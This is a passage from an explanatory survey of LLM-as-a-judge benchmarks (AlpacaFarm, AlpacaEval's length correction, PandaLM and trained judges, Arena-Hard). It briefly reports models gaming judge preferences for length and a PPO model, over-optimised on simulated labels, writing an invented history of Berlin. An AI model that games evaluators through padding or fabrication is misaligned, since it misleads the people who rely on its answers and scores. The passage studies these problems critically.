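The simulated win rates matched human results less closely than the simulated rankings did. They were about nine points higher than the human win rates for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and about eight points lower for PPO. Self-preference may have contributed, since AlpacaFarm found that simulated annotators favoured answers from their own underlying model. The best penalty for moving away from the starting model was also ten times as strong with human labels as with simulated ones, so a researcher who picks a method using simulated labels still has to retune its training settings for human ones.

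The paper gives three different figures for the savings:

- The pool used for evaluation cost $12 per 1,000 verdicts, against $300 for crowdworkers, which makes it 25 times cheaper.
- The noisy version used for training cost $6 per 1,000, or 50 times less, because coin tosses supplied half of its labels.
- A complete experiment cost $70 instead of $3,150, or 45 times less. At these prices, 10,000 training labels come to $60 and one evaluation to about $10.

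### Models trained on the simulated labels

Dubois and colleagues tested whether the cheap simulated labels could replace human ones in training. They trained a PPO model on the noisy pool's labels and had people evaluate it. The model won 43% of comparisons with Davinci003, no improvement on the starting model's 44%, while PPO with human labels won 55%.

The researchers attribute this to a trade-off in which a simulator noisy enough to reproduce over-optimisation also gives models worse training labels. PPO trained on the single GPT-4 annotator's labels did better, at 50%, though still five points below PPO trained on human labels. A consistent judge is therefore a better choice than a noisy one for anyone who wants to use the resulting model directly.

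Noise is probably not the whole explanation. In the simulator, PPO apparently raised the win rate from 37% to 47% in an evaluation with no flipped labels. Despite the noise, training had therefore taught the model something that the simulated annotators preferred but the crowdworkers did not.

The models' answers suggest how this could happen. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the starting model replied in one sentence that the German people had made it. The model trained on simulated labels wrote a long, invented history in which the "Tubal and Jabal tribes" arrived around 2300 BC and the Romans later renamed the city "Berlinium". The model trained on human labels also wrote a long answer, which wrongly said that Otto von Bismarck was the mayor of Berlin.

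## How does AlpacaEval rank models and correct for length?

AlpacaFarm compares training methods by their win rates against a fixed baseline, and the same procedure can rank finished models. In May 2023 its team released the procedure as a separate tool, *AlpacaEval*, with a public leaderboard. AlpacaEval uses the same 805 instructions, slightly reformatted. A single GPT-4 judge replaces AlpacaFarm's 13 simulated annotators and compares each answer with the baseline's, again in random order.

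Version 1 kept AlpacaFarm's baseline, Davinci003, but strong models soon beat it easily. GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3%, Claude 88.4% and ChatGPT 86.1%. Version 2, released in January 2024, uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. GPT-4's win rate against this stronger baseline was 23.6%.

Developers could add models to the leaderboard by submitting the models' answers. The maintainers offered to rerun a model only if it was in the top five.

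### The judge prompts

The version 1 prompt tells the judge to rank two answers by quality and to give "the ranking that the majority of humans would give". *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) reproduces it in full. The version 2 prompt, which appears in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), tells the judge to consider "quality and relevance" and pick the best output "from a human perspective". Neither prompt defines quality or gives any guidance on length. AlpacaEval mostly relies on the judge's own estimate of what people prefer, whereas MT-Bench lists six factors to consider.

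In version 2 the judge replies with a single letter, m or M, and no explanation. The software reads the probability that the judge assigns to each letter, so an answer whose letter has a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a win. The designers made these changes partly to save money, and were surprised that the changes also reduced the judge's preference for long answers.

The designers chose among judge prompts using about 650 comparisons that four crowdworkers had each labelled for AlpacaFarm. They measured how often each judge agreed with the human majority, what it cost, how consistent it was, and how often it chose the longer answer. With the Vicuna team's prompt, the judge agreed with the majority 65.3% of the time and chose the longer answer 74% of the time. An improved version of a prompt from Aviary, another evaluation tool, produced the highest agreement of the prompts they describe,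 at 69.8%, but the judge still chose the longer answer 73% of the time. The designers reworded this prompt and accepted slightly lower agreement (69.2%) in exchange for a judge that chose the longer answer less often (68%).

The designers were right not to rely only on agreement with the crowdworkers, because the crowdworkers favoured long answers too. The designers also suspected that they cared more about style than facts. Each of the crowdworkers' labels compares an answer with one from Davinci003, so the labels cannot be used to measure how well the judge compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the version 2 baseline.

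### How much an instruction about length changes the score

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model could change its score by varying the length of its answers. They added a sentence to each request, asking either for as much detail as possible or for a concise answer that still contained all the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo's detailed answers won 64.3% of the time against its ordinary answers, and its concise answers won 22.9%. With no added sentence, its win rate is 50% by definition.

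Weaker models also gained from being asked for detail. Claude 2.1's win rate was normally 15.7%, below the 18.3% of the open model Mixtral-8x7B, but it rose to 24.4% with this request. A developer could therefore overtake a competitor without improving the model.

### The length-controlled win rate

In March 2024 the leaderboard adopted a corrected score, the length-controlled win rate. It estimates how often the judge would have preferred a model's answers if they had been as long as the baseline's. Nobody shortens or lengthens any answers, and the judge's verdicts stay the same. The correction comes from a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts the probability of an outcome from several factors. For a tested model m, a baseline b and one instruction, it is

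P(judge prefers m) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γ]

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the same curve that the Bradley-Terry model uses. The three terms are:

- **Model.** θₘ − θ_b is the difference in general strength between the tested model and the baseline.
- **Length.** d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so the first few hundred extra characters matter more than the next few hundred. φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
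- **Instruction.** γ describes how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b describes how much that difficulty affects the comparison. The baseline may be much better at code than at poetry, for example.

Dubois and colleagues first estimated γ for each instruction from the verdicts on all models together. They then fitted the other values separately for each model, so that adding a model to the leaderboard would not change other models' scores. A mild penalty on φ makes the regression attribute a model's results to its strength first and only then to length.

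To get the corrected score, the software sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability for each instruction, and takes the average:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γ]

In an invented example with two instructions, the tested model is somewhat weaker than the baseline (θₘ − θ_b = −0.5) but writes longer answers, which the judge favours (φ = 1). The standard deviation s is 500 characters, and ψₘ − ψ_b is 1.

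| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 500 characters | 1,000 characters | |
| Model term | −0.50 | −0.50 | |
| Length term | +0.76 | +0.96 | |
| Instruction term | +0.50 | −0.50 | |
| Predicted preference | 68.2% | 49.1% | 58.6% |
| With the length term at zero | 50.0% | 26.9% | 38.4% |

The model appears to beat the baseline but loses to it after the correction. Doubling the extra length from 500 to 1,000 characters raises the length term only from 0.76 to 0.96.

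The formula keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 30% into 70%. Dividing the win rate by answer length would not preserve them.

### How well the correction works

The correction reduced the effect of the added sentences, though by very different amounts for different models.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Corrected win rate, concise to detailed |
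|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

The length correction almost eliminated the effect for Mixtral. For Claude 2.1, it only narrowed the gap between the win rates for detailed and concise answers from 15 points to 12, although the ratio between them fell more sharply, from 2.7 to 1.7. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raised its corrected score from its usual 25.3% to 30.3%, level with GPT-4's usual 30.2%. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a detailed answer can include useful information that a concise one leaves out.

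Dubois and colleagues also compared the leaderboard with Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, correcting win rates for length raised the Spearman rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's voters may well like long answers too, so the increase suggests that raw AlpacaEval scores rewarded length more than those voters did. However, the increase just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the evidence is not conclusive.

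The correlation is lower when the models are closer in quality. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) put it at 0.908 for 20 top models, slightly below MT-Bench's 0.913. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found a much larger benefit from the length correction, which raised the correlation from 0.814 to 0.950 for their 20 models. But part of that improvement comes from comparing AlpacaEval with a version of Arena's ranking that also adjusts for length and formatting.

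Xu and colleagues also tested how much the choice of baseline matters. They ranked the 20 models by raw win rate 20 times, using each model as the baseline once, and only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking. One reason is that the judge can prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A. For three models of similar quality, this happened on about 8% of the instructions. When every model was compared with every other, the correlation with Arena rose from 0.950 to 0.964 with length control.

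### When length is part of the answer

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. But users sometimes need a longer answer. If someone asks for a week of dinner ideas, an answer that leaves out several days is shorter and worse. The regression has no measure of completeness, so it may attribute part of that answer's disadvantage to length and remove that part from the score. A model that writes more because it covers more can also lose credit.

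The correction also takes the baseline's length as its standard, and the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, averages 2,049 characters per answer. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140. The correction raised that version's win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. The corrected score estimates how the model would have done with answers almost twice as long, assuming the extra text was as good as the rest. That assumption is untested, because the judge never graded such answers.

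*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, objects that many requests have no correct length. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on who is asking and whether they are reading on a phone. The researchers trained a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% as they varied the limit. The original model scored 22.9%, and the new version at its best setting matched Mistral Medium, a commercial model.

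This shows that the corrected score still depends on length, though part of the six-point difference may reflect better answers at some lengths. To address this, the researchers put a word limit in each request. An answer over the limit loses automatically, and the judge compares the rest as usual. GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit almost half the time. A word limit removes the ambiguity about length, but the benchmark's designers have to decide how long an answer should be.

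The ambiguity also affects researchers who use AlpacaEval to check their training methods. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences did poorly on AlpacaEval 2. Its answers were about 200 characters longer than a comparison model's, and the researchers thought the length correction was the likely cause, but the score alone doesn't show whether the extra text was padding.

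The length correction adjusts a model's overall score, which is enough for a leaderboard. *One Bias After Another* (2026) points out that a developer who generates 64 answers to one request and keeps the highest-scoring one needs scoring that doesn't favour length among those 64 answers. A correction calculated over all requests together doesn't guarantee that.

### AlpacaEval in 2025 and 2026

The AlpacaEval leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024 and includes none of the leading models of 2025 or 2026, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry from the software company Klu. The leaderboard also proved open to gaming. The software still receives small updates and has offered GPT-4.1 as a judge since August 2025, but scores from that judge are not comparable with the published ones.

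Researchers still use the benchmark to test training methods, which is close to its original purpose. It costs under $10 per model, and its designers recommended it for quick checks during development but advised against using it to decide whether to release a model. *AdaDPO* (2026) reports both raw and corrected win rates for a new variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Across 16 combinations of training settings, the new method had a clear advantage over ordinary DPO on the corrected score, beating it 13 times, but only a slight one on the raw score, beating it 9 times.

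Papers that report AlpacaEval results no longer all follow the same procedure. The 2025 paper that reproduces the version 1 prompt used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge instead of GPT-4. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) used the version 1 baseline, Davinci003, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Most of the training methods it tested raised the raw win rate, but many lowered the length-corrected win rate.

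Other researchers have used only the length correction. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to answers tailored to individual users. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies it to translations, where raw and corrected win rates differ by only one or two points. A small difference is expected because the source text largely determines how long a translation should be.

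In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran the version 2 instructions and baseline with ten more recent models and three newer judges. The judges' raw win rates gave similar rankings, with Kendall's tau between 0.87 and 0.96. But depending on the judge, two to four of the nine pairs of adjacent models were too close to separate, mainly because 805 instructions are a limited sample.

Length still affected the order. All three judges ranked Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, above Claude Opus 4.5. Qwen's answers averaged 2,577 characters and Claude's averaged 1,471. When Ayyagari counted only the instructions on which a model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length, two of the three judges ranked Claude higher. A second length adjustment also gave no consistent winner. However, the smaller Qwen3-Next-80B beat Qwen3-235B with every judge, before and after the adjustments.

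## What does PandaLM measure, and can a small trained model be the judge?

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use judge models that researchers pay OpenAI to run. Researchers have to send OpenAI every answer, and scores are hard to reproduce because OpenAI can change or withdraw the models. In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead trained a small open model to judge answers. Anyone can download it, keep the same version and run it on private data without paying per verdict.

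PandaLM is meant to help developers choose training settings. When they train an assistant on example answers, they must decide how much the model changes at each step (the learning rate) and how many times it goes through the examples (the number of epochs). Many teams copied the settings of Stanford's Alpaca. Searching for better ones requires training many versions of a model and comparing their answers, which is expensive with human graders or a paid judge model.

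### A judge trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts

The team trained five models of about 7 billion parameters (LLaMA, Bloom, Cerebras-GPT, OPT and Pythia) on the same examples with Alpaca's settings. The models then answered requests from Alpaca's 52,000 training instructions. GPT-3.5 compared the answers in pairs. For each pair, it gave a verdict (1, 2 or tie), a short reason and a reference answer of its own.

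GPT-3.5 sometimes changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. PandaLM discarded those pairs, along with badly formatted replies, and kept 300,000 examples. It used them to train LLaMA-7B to reproduce GPT-3.5's output, and also trained a 70B version from Llama 2. Discarding the flipped verdicts kept much of GPT-3.5's position bias out of the training data. It probably also removed many close calls, because a verdict flips most easily when two answers are about equally good.

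The team designed GPT-3.5's instructions to cover correctness, conciseness, clarity, adherence to instructions, comprehensiveness and formality. PandaLM's own judge prompt includes none of these criteria, only a request for an evaluation and a reference answer. Training builds the criteria into the judge, so users have no list to edit. In effect, PandaLM estimates which answer GPT-3.5 would prefer when instructed to consider those six criteria, and it gives one overall verdict without scoring each criterion separately.

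### The human test set

Wang and colleagues tested the judge on requests from the human evaluation set of Self-Instruct, one of AlpacaEval's sources, with answers from the same five models. After training on the same six criteria, three annotators from an annotation company independently labelled each pair of answers. They also looked for faults such as logical fallacies, repetition and irrelevance.

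The annotators' average kappas were 0.85, 0.86 and 0.88, far above the roughly 0.5 for the two experts who checked Chatbot Arena votes. But the team kept only about 1,000 of its roughly 2,500 original pairs, dropping those on which the annotators strongly disagreed. It said the dropped pairs required extra knowledge or information that was hard to find.

Dropping disagreements raises the agreement rate. If two people agree on 60 of 100 pairs and a researcher deletes 35 of the other 40, their agreement rises from 60% to 92%. The kappas therefore measure agreement on the filtered pairs and are weak evidence of how reliably people apply the six criteria. The filter also makes the test easier for a judge, since most of the remaining pairs have a fairly clear winner. Accuracy on ordinary pairs would probably be lower.

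### How accurate was PandaLM?

The table shows how often each judge matched the human label. For each kind of verdict, F1 combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that were right with the share of pairs with that human label that the judge found.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 66.5% | 61.8% |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| PandaLM-70B | 66.9% | 69.2% |

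The paper's abstract describes the 7B judge as comparable to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it was about four points less accurate than GPT-3.5 and seven points less accurate than GPT-4. The 70B judge was correct on only four more of the 999 pairs than GPT-4. Its F1 lead is larger, but the two F1 scores were probably calculated differently. The 70B judge's recall is identical to its accuracy, which always happens when recall is averaged across verdicts and weighted by how common each one is, while GPT-4's recall differs from its accuracy. Weighting reduces the influence of ties, which are rare in this test set and hard to predict.

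All the accuracy figures also depend on how ties were recorded. The team ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts conflicted. People called 105 ties, while GPT-4 had 330 and PandaLM-7B had 297. At least 225 of GPT-4's 335 errors were therefore ties on pairs where people had a preference.

PandaLM-7B did much better at comparing whole models, the task it was built for. It picked the same model as people did in nine of the ten pairings, and in the tenth the human verdicts were split 49 to 47.

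### Choosing training settings

The team then used PandaLM-7B to search 80 combinations of training settings for each of the five models. For LLaMA, the search selected half of Alpaca's learning rate and four epochs instead of three. Human experts compared the resulting models with versions trained with Alpaca's settings on 170 requests. On average, the new versions won 79.8 comparisons, lost 25.2 and tied 65. With GPT-4 as the judge, they averaged 47.0 wins and 26.2 losses.

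Human evaluators found that all five models improved, so the small judge was good enough for this job. But the requests came from the filtered test set, so they may over-represent cases where people find answers easy to compare. The experiment also compared a search only with no search, so another judge might have found equally good settings.

Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, takes less computation than PandaLM but would have led to a different choice of settings for LLaMA. It was slightly worse with the settings selected using PandaLM (2.81 against 2.75), although people clearly preferred the answers those settings produced. Average scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little, rising for three models and falling for two.

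### Do trained judges work outside their own tests?

Other trained judges soon followed. JudgeLM, trained on GPT-4's verdicts, scores both answers in a pair. Auto-J can compare two answers or grade one, and writes a critique. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested both alongside PandaLM and Prometheus, a judge trained to apply a rubric supplied with each question.

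The small trained judges did well on tests that resembled their training data. JudgeLM-7B scored 82.4% on its own test set, close to GPT-4's 84.2%, although GPT-4 had also supplied the labels. On human votes from MT-Bench's two-turn conversations, JudgeLM scored only 48.7% and PandaLM 55.2%, while GPT-4 scored 66.9%.

They did worst on LLMBar, a test that includes pairs in which the answer that follows the instruction is less polished than the one that doesn't. Across the four sets of such pairs, PandaLM's accuracy ranged from 17% to 43% and GPT-4's from 64% to 77%, while guessing would score 50%. PandaLM had apparently learned to reward fluency or length, even though adherence to instructions was one of its six criteria.

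New instructions had little effect on these judges. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before the verdict, both kept using their old output format. Instructions to check for factual errors or toxic language barely changed Auto-J's accuracy. The one clear exception was on pairs of answers that differed in safety, where a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

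Huang and colleagues concluded that training had turned these language models into task-specific classifiers, programs that sort inputs into the categories of one dataset. To check this, they used the same data to train DeBERTa, a model about a twentieth of the size that outputs only a category. DeBERTa scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test and 72.3% on PandaLM's, where the released PandaLM-7B scored 69.0%. It did much worse than Auto-J on Auto-J's test (31.7% against 53.6%), possibly because it could not read the longer answers in full.

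DeBERTa learned from the verdicts without writing any reasons, which also weakens an earlier finding. Wang and colleagues had trained a version of PandaLM on verdicts without reasons or reference answers, and its accuracy fell from 59.3% to 47.2%. They concluded that the reasons help a judge understand its task. But always picking the second answer would also score 47.2% on their test set, so that training run may have failed.

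Huang and colleagues report 69.0% for PandaLM-7B, almost ten points above the figure in the original paper for the same judge and test set. The procedures must have differed, perhaps in how they handled ties, so scores from different papers can't safely be compared.

Small judges can still be useful despite this critique. Huang and colleagues used JudgeLM to grade the half of cases in which it was most confident and GPT-4 to grade the rest. Average accuracy over four test sets rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%, at half the cost of using GPT-4 throughout.

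### Judges trained to reason first

PandaLM and JudgeLM learned by copying another model's verdicts. Since 2025, several teams have used reinforcement learning instead. The judge compares the same pair of answers several times, each time writing out its reasoning and then a verdict. Training rewards the attempts that reach the correct verdict, which makes similar reasoning more likely, so the training data doesn't need to include example reasoning.

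In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model in this way on JudgeLM's data, and it agreed with PandaLM's human labels 78.3% of the time. The same model scored 73.6% after ordinary training on the same data and 64.0% with no judge training. They say their 3B judge, which scored 77.7%, surpasses GPT-4, but they compare it with the 66.5% reported in the PandaLM paper. Huang and colleagues had measured 75.8% for a later version of GPT-4.

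The improvement did not carry over well to four newer benchmarks for judges. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgePanel* that JudgeLRM-7B did slightly better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it was trained from, on one benchmark and slightly worse on the other three. Reinforcement learning alone therefore does not solve the problem that Huang and colleagues identified.

Training on more varied questions worked better. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the judges in *J1* on 17,000 requests from real chatbot users and 5,000 mathematics problems. They needed pairs of answers with a known winner. For each user request, they produced the losing answer by having a model alter the request and answer the altered version, which gave a fluent answer to the wrong question. For mathematics, they paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The judges learned to list criteria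 for each question, write their own reference answer and recheck their work.

The table shows accuracy before and after this training. JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one on hard questions. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, and must be right both times, so guessing would score 25%. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning.

| Test | 8B judge | 70B judge |
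|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 32.3% to 42.0% | 48.6% to 60.0% |
| RewardBench | 69.5% to 85.7% | 85.4% to 93.3% |
| Human votes from Chatbot Arena | 56.4% to 60.3% | 65.9% to 66.3% |

The 70B judge became much better at spotting wrong answers but hardly any better at predicting what people prefer. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, predicted only 68.0% of the Arena votes, so the human votes themselves may limit accuracy, as on MT-Bench. The 70B judge also still showed position bias, changing its verdict on about a fifth of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped.

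Much of the progress since PandaLM comes from better starting models. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that JudgeLM-33B scores 66.6% on RewardBench. Qwen-2.5-32B, a general model of similar size with no judge training, scores 86.5%, and training it to reason about verdicts added four points. A developer who wants an open judge can get most of this improvement from a recent general model and a good prompt, and can change the criteria by editing the prompt.

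Breadth of training may matter more than reinforcement learning. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 2.5 million examples covering five kinds of grading. They trained a 20B judge without reinforcement learning, using only its own attempts that reached the right verdict. It scored 64.3% on JudgeBench, against 60.0% for the 70B J1 judge and 59.4% for its own starting model. GPT-5, a leading commercial model, scored far higher, at 84.9%, but the 20B judge slightly outscored it on choosing when and how to use software tools.

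Reinforcement learning seems to help judges with unfamiliar formats. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), judges trained only to grade single images then had to choose between two. The judge trained by reinforcement learning adapted, while the one trained on example verdicts struggled. The best judge in Qian and colleagues' comparison was trained both ways, first on records of several models debating a verdict and then by reinforcement learning. This 14B-parameter judge scored 74.5% on JudgeBench when only one order of the answers was counted, compared with 67.1% for the next best model.

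Even a good trained judge can become outdated. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On competition mathematics, every judge became less accurate, and retraining on the newer answers recovered up to 7.6 points. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions that had not appeared in training. The study did not cover reinforcement learning.

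PandaLM is meant to give repeatable results. A judge that never changes does give the same verdicts, but it gradually becomes worse at grading new models. Singh and colleagues found that retrained judges graded the older answers about as well as the original judges did. A team can therefore update its judge and regrade its old answers, though the new scores would replace the earlier ones.

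## How do Arena-Hard and WildBench use real users' questions?

MT-Bench ranks models in much the same order as Chatbot Arena's voters, but it often can't show that one strong model is better than another. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the paper on the Arena-Hard benchmark, puts the rank correlation between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena at 0.899. Yet MT-Bench confirmed only about a quarter of the orderings that Arena's votes had settled with confidence. The paper's table gives this share as 26.6%, which is probably correct. Its text gives 22.6%, which the table lists under a different measure.

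LMSYS released Arena-Hard in April 2024, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released WildBench the same spring. Both replace questions written for a test with harder ones that people had already asked chatbots.

### Separability and confidence agreement

The Arena-Hard team judged benchmarks by two measures that take uncertainty into account. One of them, separability, is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. The software computes these intervals by resampling the judge's verdicts at random 100 times, recalculating every score each time, and taking the range that covers 95% of the results. On the first Arena-Hard leaderboard, Claude 3 Sonnet's interval ran from 44.7 to 49.0 and Claude 3 Haiku's from 38.7 to 44.0, so the benchmark separated them. Llama 3 70B's interval, 38.6 to 43.5, overlapped with Haiku's.

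Confidence agreement measures how well a benchmark agrees with Chatbot Arena on the pairs of models that Arena's votes separate. A pair counts +1 if the benchmark separates it in the same order, −1 if it separates it in the opposite order, and 0 if it can't separate it. The confidence agreement is the average over these pairs.

Suppose the votes rank four models A, B, C, D and separate all six pairs. One benchmark scores them 8.2, 8.0, 7.8 and 7.0, each ± 0.3. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. But the intervals of A, B and C overlap, and only the three pairs that include D are separate, so the confidence agreement is 3/6, or 50%. A second benchmark separates all six pairs but puts B above A, which lowers its rank correlation to 0.8. Its confidence agreement is still higher than the first benchmark's, at (5 − 1)/6, or 67%.

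MT-Bench resembles the first benchmark. LMSYS compared 20 models, or 190 pairs. A separability of 22.6% means that MT-Bench separated 43 pairs, while Arena's votes separated about 163. Even if MT-Bench had ordered all 43 correctly, its agreement could not have been much above 43/163, or 26%. LMSYS measured 26.1%, so MT-Bench hardly ever confidently ranked a pair in the opposite order to the voters. Its agreement was low mostly because it left so many pairs unseparated.

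### How Arena-Hard chooses 500 prompts

LMSYS started with 200,000 requests from Chatbot Arena. An OpenAI model converted each request into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar subjects, and a clustering program sorted the requests into more than 4,000 topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo then gave each request a point for every one of these seven qualities it had:

- It asks for a specific output.
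- It draws on knowledge of a particular field.
- It has several parts, variables or levels of reasoning.
- It calls for problem-solving.
- It calls for some creativity.
- It needs a technically accurate answer.
- It relates to a real-world application.

Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs had high average scores, while "Design Styles and Influences" had a low one. LMSYS kept 250 topics with an average score of at least 6 and drew two requests at random from each. The seven qualities describe good test questions, and the judge uses other criteria to grade the answers.

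To check the scoring, LMSYS took 50 requests at each score and had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers from GPT-4 and Llama 70B. GPT-4's lead grew with the score, and the same pattern appeared for other pairs of a stronger and a weaker model. Requests with more of the qualities therefore widen the gap between models, at least when GPT-4 is the judge.

Arena-Hard's prompts are real requests, but they over-represent programmers and are a poor sample of what people ask. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, classified over 57% of them as coding and debugging. Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, add that the prompts are all in English and that few concern law or medicine.

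### From verdicts to a score

The judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, originally the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own answer to the request, then assesses the two answers for helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity, errors and missing information. It gives one of five verdicts: either answer is much better or slightly better, or the two tie. The software runs every comparison with the answers in both orders, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model.

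Arena-Hard counts a large win as three wins, a small win as one, and a tie as half a win for each side. If a model narrowly wins five of ten comparisons, ties two and loses three badly, its ordinary win rate is 60%. With the weights, it has 5 + 1 = 6 points and the baseline has 9 + 1 = 10, so its share is 6/16, or 37.5%. The software fits a Bradley-Terry model to the weighted verdicts and converts the result into a win rate against the baseline. Because each model is compared only with the baseline, this should equal the simple share, unless the software also corrects for style.

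In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had the judge skip the written answer and the reasoning and return only a verdict. Ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts, and the tested model's score fell by about four points. The shorter prompt also left out the instruction to look for errors, so the experiment can't show which omission caused these changes.

LMSYS's first comparison, over the same 20 models, gave these results:

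| Benchmark | Separability | Confidence agreement | Rank correlation | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 26.1% | 0.913 | $10 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 83.2% | 81.2% | 0.908 | $10 |
| Arena-Hard | 87.4% | 89.1% | 0.941 | $25 |

The 2024 paper raised Arena-Hard's agreement to 90.8%. The conference version by Li, Chiang and colleagues (2025) gives a cost of $20 and a 98.6% correlation with human rankings.

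A benchmark can give narrow confidence intervals around scores that voters would dispute, so high separability is only useful if the judge's verdicts match people's preferences. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, separability fell only to 83.7%, but agreement with the voters dropped from 89.1% to 66.7%. Claude rarely rated one answer much better than another and tended to treat coding and mathematical mistakes as minor.

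LMSYS also used each benchmark to forecast the probability that Arena's voters would rank one model above another. It graded these forecasts with the Brier score, which rewards confidence only where it is justified. The score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Arena-Hard scored 0.07, MT-Bench 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11. AlpacaEval came last despite its high agreement, presumably because the Brier score penalises confident mistakes heavily.

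Raju and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten highly rated models and found a separability of 80% and an agreement of 75.5%, lower than LMSYS's figures. They also report a rank correlation of only 0.187, which is inconsistent with 75.5% agreement. That agreement implies that the two rankings order 34 of the 45 pairs of models the same way, in which case their Spearman correlation can't be below about 0.33.

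### Style control

LMSYS developed style control in August 2024 for Chatbot Arena's human votes, and Arena-Hard later adopted it for the judge's verdicts. The method adds the length of the answers and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages as features in the Bradley-Terry model (LMSYS, *Does style matter?*, 2024).

P(A beats B) = logistic[(a − b) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄]

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the relative difference between the answers in one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature. For length, z starts as

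(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and the software then rescales it so that the four effects are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes a difference of 20 words matter more in short answers. It gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 words but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. The style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths.

On Chatbot Arena, the effect of length was 0.249, and the effects of the other three features were between 0.019 and 0.031. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. The regression may then attribute the improvement to length, as AlpacaEval's correction can.

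### Arena-Hard version 2

Version 2 of LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* dates from about April 2025. It has 500 new hard prompts, of which Yorke counts 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics. The baseline for these is OpenAI's o3-mini. A separate set of 250 creative writing prompts restores some of the lost variety. A model can rank very differently on the two sets. In the tables of *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), o3-mini at high reasoning effort ranks fifth on the hard prompts and eighteenth on creative writing.

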